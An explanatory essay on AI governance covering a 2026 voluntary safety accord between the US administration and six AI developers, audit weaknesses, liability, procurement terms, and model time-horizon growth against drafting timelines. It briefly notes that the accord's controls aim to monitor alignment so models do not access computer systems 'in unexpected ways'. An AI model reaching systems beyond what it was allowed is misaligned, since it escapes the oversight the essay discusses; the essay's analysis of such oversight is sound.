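On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. At a meeting on 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

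- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces how it will introduce internal controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board aims to meet to review compliance.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment so that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways". This is closer to alignment than anything in NIST's framework, and the dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments. By February, anyone can ask whether a company has an auditor and whether the committee has met.

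It will be much harder to tell whether the audits are meaningful. The companies are to hire auditors a month before their standards are due, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor could then confirm that a company followed a weak rule perfectly, as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The committee and the internal team are part of the company, which also pays the auditor. Publishing the standards and a summary of each audit would let outsiders compare the six companies.

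The accord could still affect companies that never signed it. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct. In a negligence lawsuit, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care. If six large developers have outside auditors and a seventh doesn't, a victim's lawyer could argue that the seventh didn't take reasonable care.

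Customers can act without waiting for a court or legislature. The hospital that wants software to sort patients' messages could require its supplier to follow NIST's framework or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a supplier that failed would breach the contract. The hospital could also add the number that NIST and ISO leave out, such as a maximum miss rate of 2%. A single hospital has little chance of imposing terms on a frontier developer, but a government that buys for hundreds of agencies has a better one.

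### Drafting time set against model progress

AI models keep improving while people draft frameworks and standards. One measure of this progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time. METR, the independent evaluator, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026, UK AISI put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Four months is therefore a reasonable middle value for the doubling time.

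Task length grows during drafting by a factor of 2 to the power of the number of doublings, which is the drafting time divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, a nine-month project spans 9/4 = 2.25 doublings, and an 18-month project spans 4.5.

| If task length doubles every | During 9 months of drafting | During 18 months of drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 3.1 doublings, or 8 times longer | 6.2 doublings, or 71 times longer |
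| 4 months | 2.25 doublings, or 5 times longer | 4.5 doublings, or 23 times longer |
| 196 days | 1.4 doublings, or 2.6 times longer | 2.8 doublings, or 7 times longer |

NIST's Generative AI Profile and the EU code each took about nine months to write, and NIST's original framework took 18. Suppose drafters starting today want extra safeguards for any model that can do an hour's work, because the best models have just reached that level. At the middle rate, the best models would manage nearly five hours' work after nine months and about 23 hours' work after 18. The threshold would then cover many ordinary models, with no safeguards specific to the most capable ones.

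The estimate for 18 months ranges from seven to 71 times, so drafters can't plan around a single figure. The pace could also speed up or slow down. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which makes it hard to tell whether the trend still holds for the best models.

Task length is also only a rough guide to risk, and a model with five times the time horizon may be slightly more dangerous or vastly more so. METR's tasks come largely from software work, and a model that can program for a day is not necessarily better at persuading people or at biology. A short task can also be more dangerous than a long one, since one correct answer to a chemist's question could do more damage than a week of bookkeeping. The measure also does not account for a model's safeguards, who can use it, or whether it stays within its instructions.

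Requirements that name a benchmark, a score or a list of dangerous skills become outdated fastest. Duties to give a named person the authority to stop a release, to keep logs for a fixed period and to warn victims within a set number of days will make as much sense in five years as they do now. A numerical risk tolerance, such as SaferAI's example of a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack, also lasts well, because the limit stays the same even as better models make it harder to stay within.

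Apart from the risk tolerance, the durable requirements are mostly about organisations, and readers can learn little from them about how a particular model behaves. Drafters can partly avoid this trade-off by putting the lasting duty in the main text and the current tests in an annex that a smaller group updates every few months. That group would then decide much of what the standard requires in practice, so outsiders should be able to see who is in it and comment on its changes.
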